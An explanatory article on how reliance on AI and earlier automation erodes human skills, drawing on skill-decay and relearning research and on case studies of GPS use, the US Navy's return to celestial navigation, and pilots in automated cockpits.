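# Early signs that human skill loss from reliance on AI is becoming irreversible

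## What it means to lose a capability, and to lose it for good

Skill loss from reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) is a decline in people's ability to do a task themselves after they hand it to an AI system and practise it less. Psychologists earlier raised the same worry about automatic controls in factories and aircraft, and others later raised it about calculators and satellite navigation. Researchers in medicine, software and education now study this skill loss in people who use chatbots, coding assistants and diagnostic software.

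People can often regain a faded skill with practice, so a decline is not necessarily permanent. Whether it becomes permanent depends on how long the skill would take to rebuild and how long the people who need it can wait. Judging this requires distinguishing several similar-sounding terms.

### Assisted and unaided performance

Assisted performance is how well a person or team does a task with AI available, and unaided performance is how well they do it without AI. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical bookkeeper catches 80 of every 100 ledger mistakes by herself and 90 with the AI checker her firm has just bought. Two years later, the software has improved and she lets it do most of the searching. She now catches 95 with it, but only 70 when it is down. Her employer records steady improvement because it sees only the finished ledgers.

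The gap between her two scores has grown from 10 points to 25. Five of the 15 extra points come from her higher assisted score and ten from her own decline, but nobody could know that without testing her alone. If she had still caught 80 by herself, the gap would have widened even though she had lost nothing. A withdrawal test settles whether skill has been lost. In this test, the AI becomes unavailable, on purpose or by accident, and someone measures what people can still do.

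Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that doctors' good results with AI may hide worse results once it is removed. Part of the reason is that effort during practice can strengthen what people retain, so they may learn little from a task that AI makes easy. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, describes workers who rely on AI in this way as "borrowing skills from the AI". In the best-known measured case, after AI was introduced, colonoscopy specialists in Poland found precancerous growths less often when working without it than they had before.

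### Deskilling, never-skilling and letting a skill go

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Both terms are now common in writing on medical training, often alongside a third, mis-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines mis-skilling as acquiring a flawed competence that looks like real learning.

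Deskilling and never-skilling need different remedies and different measurements. A surgeon whose skill has faded can usually relearn it in less time than the original training took, and the share of time saved is called relearning savings. A trainee who never learned the operation has no such savings and needs the full training. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same surgeon before and after the AI is introduced. Trainees have no earlier skill to measure, so detecting never-skilling requires comparing those who learned with AI against others who learned without it.

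Some authors use "deskilling" to mean a reduction in the skill a task requires. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins with this older sense before turning to the erosion of doctors' own reasoning. A firm can simplify a job overnight by installing software, but the worker keeps her skill until disuse wears it down. The question of whether a skill can be recovered applies only to the worker's loss.

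Not every lost skill is worth regretting. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to scribes. Printers don't need scribes in case a press breaks down. A skill is safe to lose when nobody will need it to replace the tool or check its output. If a hospital board decides that its laboratory will never again count blood cells by eye, and buys a second machine as a backup, it has chosen to give up the skill. If the staff at another hospital stop counting by eye and no one notices, that hospital has lost a capability without choosing to, even if technicians at both hospitals would score the same on a test.

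People will disagree about which skills are acceptable to lose, and the answer changes as tools become more reliable. Crowston, also quoted in Communications of the ACM, would have people keep a few skills however capable the tools become, including checking a calculation and writing clearly.

### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that automation erodes the skill people need when it fails. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few moves and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical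 skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the machine may have become a novice again. Operators also tend to take over when the plant needs better handling than usual, because a failure usually means that something unusual is happening.

Knowledge also fades without use. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that their successors would lack the skills those plants still depended on, a problem now commonly called never-skilling. The paper concludes its discussion of training by saying that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on human training, because their operators so rarely get any practice.

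Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over without warning lacks that feel, however skilled she is. In a withdrawal test, a poor result in the first minutes after the AI is removed can therefore reflect the sudden takeover as well as faded skill.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper that cites earlier studies of operators but does not measure how fast skills fade. Bainbridge also limited the argument to cases where the work has to go on and people have time to act. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine can stop itself, and if a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. A second AI system from another supplier could also handle some of the remaining cases, provided the two do not fail together.

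Within those limits, the argument has lasted. The review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies persisted in the three domains it examined, even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little direction. They argue that long use of these systems erodes the judgement needed to supervise them. Their paper is a position paper, and they say the evidence that the irony applies to agents is still emerging.

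### Losing a skill as a person, a profession or an institution

A person loses a capability when she can no longer do the task well enough without help. A profession loses it when too few members can do the task or teach it to newcomers. An institution, such as a hospital or a tax office, loses it when it cannot get the work done without AI, regardless of what its individual employees can do.

A capability can be lost at one level without being lost at another. If half of a country's radiologists got out of practice, the other half could still be numerous enough to retrain them. An institution whose staff are out of practice can hire skilled people as long as the profession still produces them. An institution can also lose a capability while its staff keep the skill. For example, a warehouse may be unable to take stock by hand even though every clerk knows how, because it has thrown out the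 paper forms and employs only a third of the clerks it would need. Even if every practitioner stays in practice, a profession will lose a skill once they all retire if no trainees learn it.

A study of accountants shows the difference between individuals losing a skill and a profession losing it. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues followed a group who had relied on a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. This was a loss for them and a problem for their employer, but it doesn't show that the profession had lost those skills, since accountants elsewhere presumably still did the tasks every month.

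### Covering an outage and returning by plan

An institution that says it could manage without AI may mean that it could cover a sudden outage, keeping essential work going for days or weeks with the people, forms and procedures it already has. Or it may mean that it could return to working without AI by plan, over years, with time to recruit and retrain. Covering an outage depends on fallback capacity, which is what share of its normal work an institution can do without AI, and for how long. A planned return depends on rebuild time, which is how long it would take to restore a lost capacity to the level needed.

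An institution can lose the ability to cover an AI outage and still be able to return to working without AI. For example, a benefits office might decide 1,000 claims a week, with an AI system drafting every decision. Its caseworkers are out of practice and could decide only 150 a week by hand, so its fallback capacity is 15%. A two-week outage would leave 1,700 claims undecided, which by any reasonable standard means the office cannot cover it. But the rules are in print, and neighbouring offices still employ people who decide claims by hand and could teach the work. With two years and a budget, the office could hire and train enough staff to decide all 1,000 claims a week without AI.

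A hospital department with six veterans who remember the manual method might also get through a three-week outage comfortably, yet have no trainees and nobody to take over when the veterans leave. Passing an outage drill would be weak evidence of how it would cope in ten years. The case of the forgetful accountants is evidence only about outage cover, since what they had forgotten on the day the system went away does not show whether they needed a week or a year to relearn it.

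### When a loss is irreversible in practice

Very little that people once knew how to do is impossible to restore in principle, given unlimited time and money. Practical irreversibility is the state in which restoring a capacity would take longer or cost more than the institution could bear. If *R* is the rebuild time and *W* the longest the institution can wait, and if *C* is the cost of rebuilding and *B* the most it can pay, then the loss is practically irreversible when

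*R* > *W* or *C* > *B*.

The benefits office needs two years to retrain its caseworkers, so *R* is two years. If the AI keeps running during that time, the office can wait, and the loss is reversible as long as the office has the money. If the AI disappears tomorrow and the law allows eight weeks to decide a claim, *W* is eight weeks and the loss is practically irreversible, even though the caseworkers have lost the same amount of skill in both cases. Saying that a skill loss "is becoming irreversible" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated deadline and budget.

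Rebuild time can also grow, for instance as the people who could teach retire. In some systems the decline may pass a tipping point, after which it continues without further pressure. It may also show hysteresis, a dependence on history that means removing the cause of a change does not undo it. Practical irreversibility requires neither, because a slow, steady rise in *R* will eventually take it past *W*.

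### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator moves only after the outcome has happened. The benefits office's backlog during an outage is a lagging indicator, because fallback capacity has already gone by the time the backlog appears. A leading indicator moves early enough for someone to act before the outcome. The number of claims each caseworker decides by hand in a month might be one, if it turned out to fall well before fallback capacity did.

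A warning has to come early enough to leave time for rebuilding. If rebuilding takes two years, an accurate warning six months before capacity drops too low is of little use. Whether a sign is leading or lagging also depends on whether it is used to track individuals or the institution. A fall in caseworkers' unaided performance is a lagging sign of their own lost practice, but it may be a leading sign of the office's failure in a future outage. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". If he is right, every available indicator lags, and institutions will have to keep up practice as a precaution.

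### How widely people use AI at work

People have to use AI before it can reduce how much they practice a skill, and surveys in the United States track that use closely. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running set of survey results, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance, and was between 8% and 17% in most other industries.

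Business surveys give lower figures because they count workplaces or firms, most of them small. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, December 4, 2026) gives the latest Census Bureau reading as 25.0% of US establishments using AI, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. The 28.2% expecting to use AI within six months probably include those already using it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the national rate was 19.8% in early May, and that 37% of firms with 250 or more employees said they used AI. Readings from before November 2025 are not comparable because the Bureau widened its question that month from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts use last winter at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms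 are weighted by employment.

The share of work done with AI is a separate matter, and it bears more closely on how much practice people get. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but that it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that users had AI help for about 16% of their hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week, if they work average hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that at least one worker in five uses it in 80% of occupations, though in most of these fewer than half do, and calls this adoption "widespread but shallow".

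Most American workers are probably still practising most of what they do. But people lose skills task by task, and an average across the economy can hide a few tasks that some workers have handed over almost entirely. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Time at Work* that 55% of workers do not use AI for work even once a month, while the 9% who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup report from November, gives a better idea of which tasks are involved. Frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, though most notice no change in mental effort. Fewer hours spent writing could mean less practice, or only that the same practice now takes less time, and a survey of hours cannot show which.

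## How fast unused skills fade and how fast they come back

Practising a task less matters more if the skill fades quickly and is slow to regain. Psychologists have measured both rates since the 1880s. In most of their studies, people stopped doing the task completely, whereas people who use AI at work usually still do part of the job. The results therefore probably overstate how much skill a typical AI user would lose in the same time.

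### Relearning savings

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory by learning lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waiting, and then learning them again. He recorded how much less time he needed the second time. If *L* is the original learning time and *L*ₜ is the time needed to relearn after a gap of length *t*, then

relearning savings = (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L*.

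For example, a clerk who took 40 hours to learn a tax procedure and 10 hours to relearn it saved 30 hours, or 75%. Savings would be 100% if she had forgotten nothing and 0% if relearning took the full 40 hours.

Ebbinghaus measured forgetting by "savings", the share of the original learning time he saved when relearning a list. Savings fell quickly and then levelled off, at 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days, according to *Ebbinghaus and the forgetting curve*, a page from SuperMemo, which sells memorisation software. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports a similar curve after Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists. Each experiment had a single subject memorising meaningless syllables, so the percentages are a poor guide to how fast an accountant or a surgeon would forget.

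Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, show that if each hour of learning adds the same amount to a memory, savings equal the fraction of the memory that survives the gap, however thoroughly the person first learned the material. If the original learning took *L* hours and a fraction *f* survives, relearning the lost part takes *L*ₜ = *L*(1 − *f*) hours. Savings, defined as (*L* − *L*ₜ)/*L*, are therefore exactly *f*.

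The assumption that people learn at a steady rate seems to have held for Ebbinghaus's syllables. But most practical skills improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a clerk who relearns a task in a quarter of the original time (savings of 75%) has not necessarily kept 75% of her skill. People also get better at memorising lists in general, which can look like savings. Partly for these reasons, psychologists largely stopped using the measure.

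### Why the same score can hide different relearning times

Savings can reveal learning that an ordinary test misses. In another experiment, Ebbinghaus read lists a fixed number of times one day and learned them fully the next. Lists he had never seen took him 1,270 seconds to learn, compared with 1,167 for lists he had read eight times and 454 for lists he had read 64 times. Eight readings were only about a quarter of what he needed to learn a list, yet they saved him 103 seconds a day later.

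Two people with the same unaided score can need very different amounts of retraining. For example, two tax clerks might each get 50 of 100 returns right in a withdrawal test, when the software is off. One used to get 90 right and needs 10 hours of practice to do so again. The other learned the job with the software and has never got more than 50 right without it (never-skilling), so she might need 30 hours to reach 90. Their employer would find out about this difference only by retraining them.

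### How much skill people lose over months of disuse

Most later researchers measured how far performance drops after a gap in practice, but not how long people take to recover. They usually give the drop in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A drop of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of a group to about the 16th percentile.

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, drawing on 189 results from 53 articles. According to Tatel's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, they found almost no loss on the day of training and a loss of roughly 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Losses did not rise steadily in between, averaging 1.01 standard deviations for gaps of one to seven days but only 0.65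 for gaps of one to three months, probably because the studies in each group used different tasks. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. A second meta-analysis, by Wang and colleagues in 2013, found a smaller loss of 0.71 standard deviations after three to six months and had no data on longer gaps.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), the newest and largest meta-analysis, covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube or assembling a rifle. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained from training after about six and a half months in studies that measured accuracy, 13 months in those that measured speed, and 11 months in those that measured a mixture of the two.

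Tatel's dissertation, on which that article is based, estimates the drop in skill for particular gaps. Each cell below shows the average drop in standard deviations, then the share of the training gain that remained.

| Time without regular practice | Accuracy | Speed | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 (68%) | 0.33 (83%) | 0.77 (69%) |
| 6 months | 0.72 (52%) | 0.52 (72%) | 0.96 (61%) |
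| 12 months | 1.18 (20%) | 0.90 (52%) | 1.33 (46%) |
| 24 months | 2.12 (none) | 1.66 (12%) | 2.07 (16%) |

The drop of 2.12 standard deviations in the bottom row should not be taken literally. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, so a drop that large would leave people worse at the task than they were before training. The estimate comes from extending a straight line well past most of the data. Of the 493 gaps in the studies, 44% were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months.

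Results also varied widely around the averages. The length of the gap in practice accounted for only 14% of the variation in accuracy results and 5% in speed results. So knowing that a pilot or nurse has not done a procedure for a year gives only a rough idea of how well they would do it now.

Another reason to think that the true losses are larger is that testing a faded skill also gives people practice. If a golfer misses her first putt by two feet and then sinks the next nine, her average over ten putts looks good even though her skill had faded. Tatel used only the first attempt where a study reported it, but many studies reported only an overall score. In 378 of the 1,352 results in the dissertation, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these gaps were a week or less, but 122 were longer. In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), Ackerman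 and Tatel write that definitive answers about how much skill people retain "remain elusive".

### Which skills last longest

People hand mostly mental work to AI, so it matters whether mental skills fade faster than physical ones. In the 1998 meta-analysis, the average loss was 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. This suggests that the rates in the table, which come only from tasks involving movement, could be too low for work such as diagnosis or writing. But some of the mental tasks in the older studies were exercises like memorising nonsense syllables, which are a poor proxy for professional judgement.

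Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial ones, and more slowly on tasks with many distinct steps than on simpler ones. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a loss of 0.61 standard deviations on tasks with stable conditions and 0.20 on tasks with highly changeable ones. The real-world tasks were also the more complex ones, so it is hard to tell whether realism or complexity makes the difference. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* that complex tasks also take longer to test, which gives people more time to relearn during the test. This may account for some of the apparent durability of complex skills.

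Original mastery probably helps too. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning, which means continuing to practice after reaching the required standard, improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The 1998 meta-analysis found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of its studies did not report enough to tell how far people had overlearned. Few people reach effortless performance during training, so the averages in the table may overstate the loss for someone who did a job by hand for 20 years before getting an AI assistant.

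Occasional practice seems to slow skill loss considerably. Where people had some chance to use the skill during the gap, even if only in an earlier test, Tatel found that their accuracy fell 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly, a difference equal to most of the average monthly loss of 0.08. Tatel compared different studies rather than people randomly assigned to practise or not, so other differences between the studies could explain part of the effect. If it holds up, a worker who does one case in 20 without AI could keep much more of her skill than one who does none, although these results don't show how many cases she should do.

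### How long retraining takes

The earliest evidence on retraining comes from psychologists who experimented on themselves. Tatel describes one who learned to type over five months of daily practice. He tested how quickly he could regain the skill after 25 years without typing, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. He and others who tried similar experiments had become less skilled, but they needed much less practice to recover than they had needed to learn.

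The US Army may have to recall former soldiers in a crisis, and it planned to call up those who had left most recently first, apparently assuming they would need the least retraining. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) tested this assumption on 76 volunteers, some of whom had been away for ten years. The soldiers had five days of refresher training, including three on engineering tasks such as laying mines and setting explosives. Their average score on questions about those tasks rose from 62% to 74%, above the 70% threshold for proficiency. Scores on subjects that the course left out did not change, so the improvement probably came from the training and not from taking a second test.

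How long soldiers had been away had no consistent effect on their scores or improvement. Aptitude mattered much more. Proficiency was reached by 93% of soldiers at or above the 50th percentile on the army's aptitude test, compared with 47% of the rest. Soldiers who had completed only their initial training started behind those who had served a full tour, but by the end they had caught up with full-tour soldiers of similar aptitude.

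These results show that a few days can be enough to restore much of the knowledge behind a practical skill. The researchers did not compare the five days with the time each soldier had first needed to learn the same tasks, so the results do not give a figure for savings. The practical tests also came straight after the lessons, so a soldier who assembled a firing system correctly might have been copying what the instructor had just done, a risk that Wisher and colleagues acknowledge.

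Arthur and colleagues gave 81 students five hours of training, over two days, on a computer simulation of a rescue at a burning oil rig. The students returned for a two-hour session after an average of 73 days. Working alone, they had averaged 141 points at the end of training. They averaged 86 on their first attempt after the break and 162 by the end of the session. This implies that they regained their old level in at most two hours, at least 60% less time than the original training took. The maximum score was 600, so the students were still beginners, and the experiment is better evidence about people partway through learning than about experts.

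The students also did the task in teams of three. Teams that went straight back to working together scored 93 points lower than before the break, while teams whose members each did a ten-minute mission alone first scored only 35 points lower. Brief individual practice may be an easy way to restore much of a team's performance.

Savings can shrink the longer a skill goes unused. *Savings in the relearning of mission vocabulary* (2012) examined 304 people relearning words they had once known as missionaries in Japan and Korea. It found larger savings than any earlier study of relearning vocabulary, but they appeared to decline with time. Age may account for some of that decline. The combat engineers showed no such pattern, but they were a smaller group, and their study measured performance after a fixed course, which might hide differences in how long each of them needed.

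### The argument that loss is harmless because relearning is quick

If people relearn skills much faster than they first learned them, losing those skills matters less, because a firm could let its staff rely on AI and retrain them if it ever had to work without it. This works only if the staff once mastered the skill, can still find teachers and practice material, and have enough time.

Most people who were already experienced when AI arrived meet the condition about mastery. Even a partly learned skill is somewhat faster to relearn, as Ebbinghaus found with material he had read only eight times. But people who learned the job with AI doing the difficult parts don't meet the condition, and as they replace experienced staff, the average time needed to retrain a workforce rises.

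The retraining studies supplied teachers and practice material, so it is easy to overlook how much relearning can depend on them. The combat engineers had about one instructor for every six soldiers, and each soldier had the equipment to do the task. The students had the same simulator as before and instructions on a second screen. A typist can relearn alone with a typewriter, but a surgeon needs a qualified supervisor and either patients or a good simulator.

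Even when each person can relearn a skill quickly, a shortage of teachers can make retraining a whole workforce slow. Suppose an insurer has 120 clerks who each need 10 hours to relearn how to assess claims by hand, and two people who can each teach a group of six. Retraining everyone takes ten rounds of 10 hours, or two and a half working weeks. If one teacher has retired, it takes five weeks. If the clerks never learned the skill and need the full 40 hours each, it takes ten weeks with two teachers and 20 weeks with one. An insurer that could wait only eight weeks would be fine if its clerks were relearning the skill, even with one teacher, but in serious trouble if they were learning it for the first time.

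Whether people can relearn a skill in time depends on how many hours relearning takes, so a high percentage of savings can be misleading. With savings of 75%, a 40-hour course takes 10 hours to relearn, while five years of surgical training takes 15 months. A hospital could fit 15 months of retraining into a planned return to working without AI, but not into an outage.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) makes the time needed to relearn a skill central to its case against heavy reliance on AI. It accepts that people who lose a skill through using AI will relearn it faster than they first learned it, as is normal. But it argues that in flying, medicine and military operations "the relearning lag is itself the failure mode", because the skill is weakest when someone suddenly needs it. A doctor who needs a week to regain a skill, for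 example, may have to treat a patient before then.

Their paper is theoretical, and they have not tested their model. The model also includes a more speculative claim that recovery becomes sharply harder beyond some level of reliance. The point about delay does not depend on that claim, and older evidence supports the point. Arthur and colleagues' students scored about 40% below their previous level on their first attempt, though they recovered within two hours. Tatel cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. A few minutes of relearning is usually harmless when riding a bicycle, but a patient whose heart has stopped may not survive while a rescuer relearns what to do.

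## Navigation, flying and arithmetic: what earlier tools did to skill

Studies of complete disuse are a poor guide to how satellite navigation or an autopilot affects skill, because people who use these tools still drive and fly. Satellite navigation, cockpit automation and pocket calculators have all been common for many years, and researchers have tested users of each without the tool, with widely different results for the three. The best evidence on restoring a lost skill comes from the US Navy, which stopped teaching sailors to navigate by the stars and later resumed.

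### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

A driver who follows spoken directions does not have to work out where she is. In several experiments, people who followed a route with GPS learned less about it than people who used a map or had no aid. Failing to learn one route matters little if the driver has the device next time, but the more serious worry is that years of following directions weaken her general ability to learn a new place.

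Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions about past habits, then tested the drivers in two computer-simulated mazes.

In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform. Drivers saw the paths in pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. They could remember where the path lay in relation to landmarks, which relies on spatial memory and a brain region called the hippocampus, or they could memorise a response, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs. Drivers who had memorised responses tended to choose wrongly, so their errors showed which method they had used.

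Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first regrouped trial, with a correlation of −0.22. In the other maze they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). GPS experience accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation between drivers on these measures. Heavy users also learned both mazes about as quickly as light users. The results are therefore better evidence of a difference in how heavy users find their way than of a tendency to get lost more.

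The researchers invited all 50 drivers back, but they had not planned a follow-up and many of the drivers had moved away. Only 13 returned, an average of 3.2 years after the first test. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more in map drawing (correlation of −0.52) and on the second regrouped trial (−0.68). These correlations are large, but the group was very small, and the plausible range for the larger one ran from −0.91 to −0.10. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 22 correlations for this group, seven of which were statistically significant. They used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant.

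Poor navigators might use GPS more, rather than becoming poor navigators by using it. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because drivers who used GPS for more hours did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those ratings were a poor guide to performance. Drivers who rated themselves highly did no better in the second maze and did worse on the regrouped trials in the first. The ratings would therefore fail to identify weak navigators who think they are good.

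Later research has mostly found the same association without settling its cause. *How is GPS used?* summarises studies in which people who depended more on GPS rated their own sense of direction lower, felt more anxious about finding their way and were less able to learn the layout of new places. Dahmani and Bohbot did not test whether any decline is reversible, which would require habitual users to give up GPS for some months and then retake the tests.

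### How the US Navy dropped celestial navigation and restored it

Celestial navigation is working out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon, planets and stars above the horizon, usually with a hand-held sextant. GPS gives a far more accurate position with almost no effort. In the mid-1990s the US Navy stopped inspecting ships on the skill and removed it from the exams for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help navigate, according to Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*. It ended celestial training across the fleet in 2006.

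The Navy chose to give up celestial navigation because officers needed time to learn a complex electronic charting system. Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed the Navy's training, said that "we don't have infinite training time available" (Michigan Public, 2016). Accounts differ on when the US Naval Academy stopped teaching the subject. The Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015) says the academy cut its full course in 1998, while the academy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), says it removed the subject in 2006. Perhaps some teaching continued after the full course ended.

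The Navy brought the training back in stages as it became more worried about cyberattacks and GPS failures. Officers who navigate warships began learning the skill again in 2011, and the academy resumed lessons in 2015 on the orders of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. The Navy also added the subject to its list of required skills for officers so that a later timetable change would not remove it.

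Bringing back celestial navigation took people who still knew it, as well as an order. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy, which still had its sextants. On the USS Bonhomme Richard, only one quartermaster, who had joined the Navy in 1990, had learned celestial navigation in a classroom, and he taught the others.

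Other sources of expertise in celestial navigation had already gone. The Coast Guard Academy dropped the subject between 2005 and 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation*. The Navigation Foundation, an enthusiasts' group that once had more than 500 navigators, disbanded in 2002. Its founder, then 88, told the Los Angeles Times that the old celestial navigators had all died.

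When the Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation, students got only three hours of theory within a broader course and did not learn to use a sextant, Ocean Navigator reported. Officers at the Navy's school in Newport, Rhode Island, got 26 hours, including practice with the instrument. A count of institutions teaching the subject would have listed it as restored at both, though only the Newport officers were learning to find a ship's position.

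Getting sailors to practise celestial navigation was harder than putting it back on the timetable. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025), in *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation*, say that Navy rules have required every ship to complete a celestial navigation exercise each day since 2015. O'Donnell, who teaches at Newport, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done one. Fewer than half had, and most admitted that it was the first duty they dropped when they had paperwork to do.

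Crews have nevertheless shown they can regain the skill. In 2016 the commander of the destroyer USS Benfold wanted to sail from Japan to Guam without GPS. He wrote that he was "pretty rusty" himself, so he asked four visiting students from the Merchant Marine Academy to work with his quartermasters (Harts, in *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*). Together they sailed 1,341 miles and were never more than four miles off their planned track.

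In February 2022 the USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California in five days without electronic navigation on the bridge. O'Donnell and Chlaupek, who ran the exercise, report that the ship was five nautical miles off track after the first day and within two for the rest of the voyage. Both had to be on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the hand calculations took three to four hours a day. The crew had also taken classes and practised on two earlier ocean crossings. The voyage is good evidence that a crew can rebuild the skill, but it does not show how an unprepared crew would cope if GPS suddenly failed.

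The US Navy was still rebuilding its navigation skills in 2026. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the course for ships' navigators had grown from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and that crews crossing open ocean must now practise celestial navigation.

The Navy could reverse its loss for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. Another academy had kept the skill, the methods were in textbooks, and an officer can learn the basics in weeks. Most importantly, GPS kept working, so the Navy had years to rebuild the skill. In the terms used earlier, the rebuild time *R* was long, but the time the Navy could wait, *W*, was longer. If a war in 2010 had disabled GPS, *W* would have been very short, and few ships would have had anyone ready to navigate without GPS.

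### What automated cockpits did to pilots' skills

Airline pilots need at least two kinds of skill to fly without automation. They have to read the instruments and move the controls accurately, and they have to keep track of where the aircraft is, decide what to do next and notice when an instrument is wrong. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up well, but their mental skills, including their memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly.

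Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and switched off different systems. While arriving at an airport with the autopilot on, pilots missed 8% of their assigned speeds and 2% of their assigned altitudes. When they flew by hand without the display that shows which way to steer, they missed 15% of the speeds and 10% of the altitudes. These differences were not statistically significant.

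The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which follows the planned route for them. Only one of the 16 completed the flight without a significant error. Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults and disabled the system that would have alerted the pilots to them.

| What went wrong without the automation | Pilots, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Did not set the correct final approach course | 4 |
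| Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter away from the assigned altitude | 12 |
| Followed a faulty heading indicator off course | 6 |
| Came close to a stall because of false airspeed readings | 15 |

When an instrument failed, nearly every pilot said that something was wrong, but they had difficulty working out what it was. When the altimeter failed, five pilots did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before resolving the airspeed problem.

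These results fit the idea that people retain manual skills better than mental ones, but the pilots had also practised their manual skills more. Eleven of them at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none practised navigating by the older radio beacons used in the test. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group. Every pilot recalled considerable training in radio navigation, so deskilling is the likely explanation, though some may never have been very good at diagnosing faults.

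Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their mental skills by closely following what the automation does. However, a distracted pilot could make mistakes during the test without having lost any skill, so the correlation only weakly supports this suggestion.

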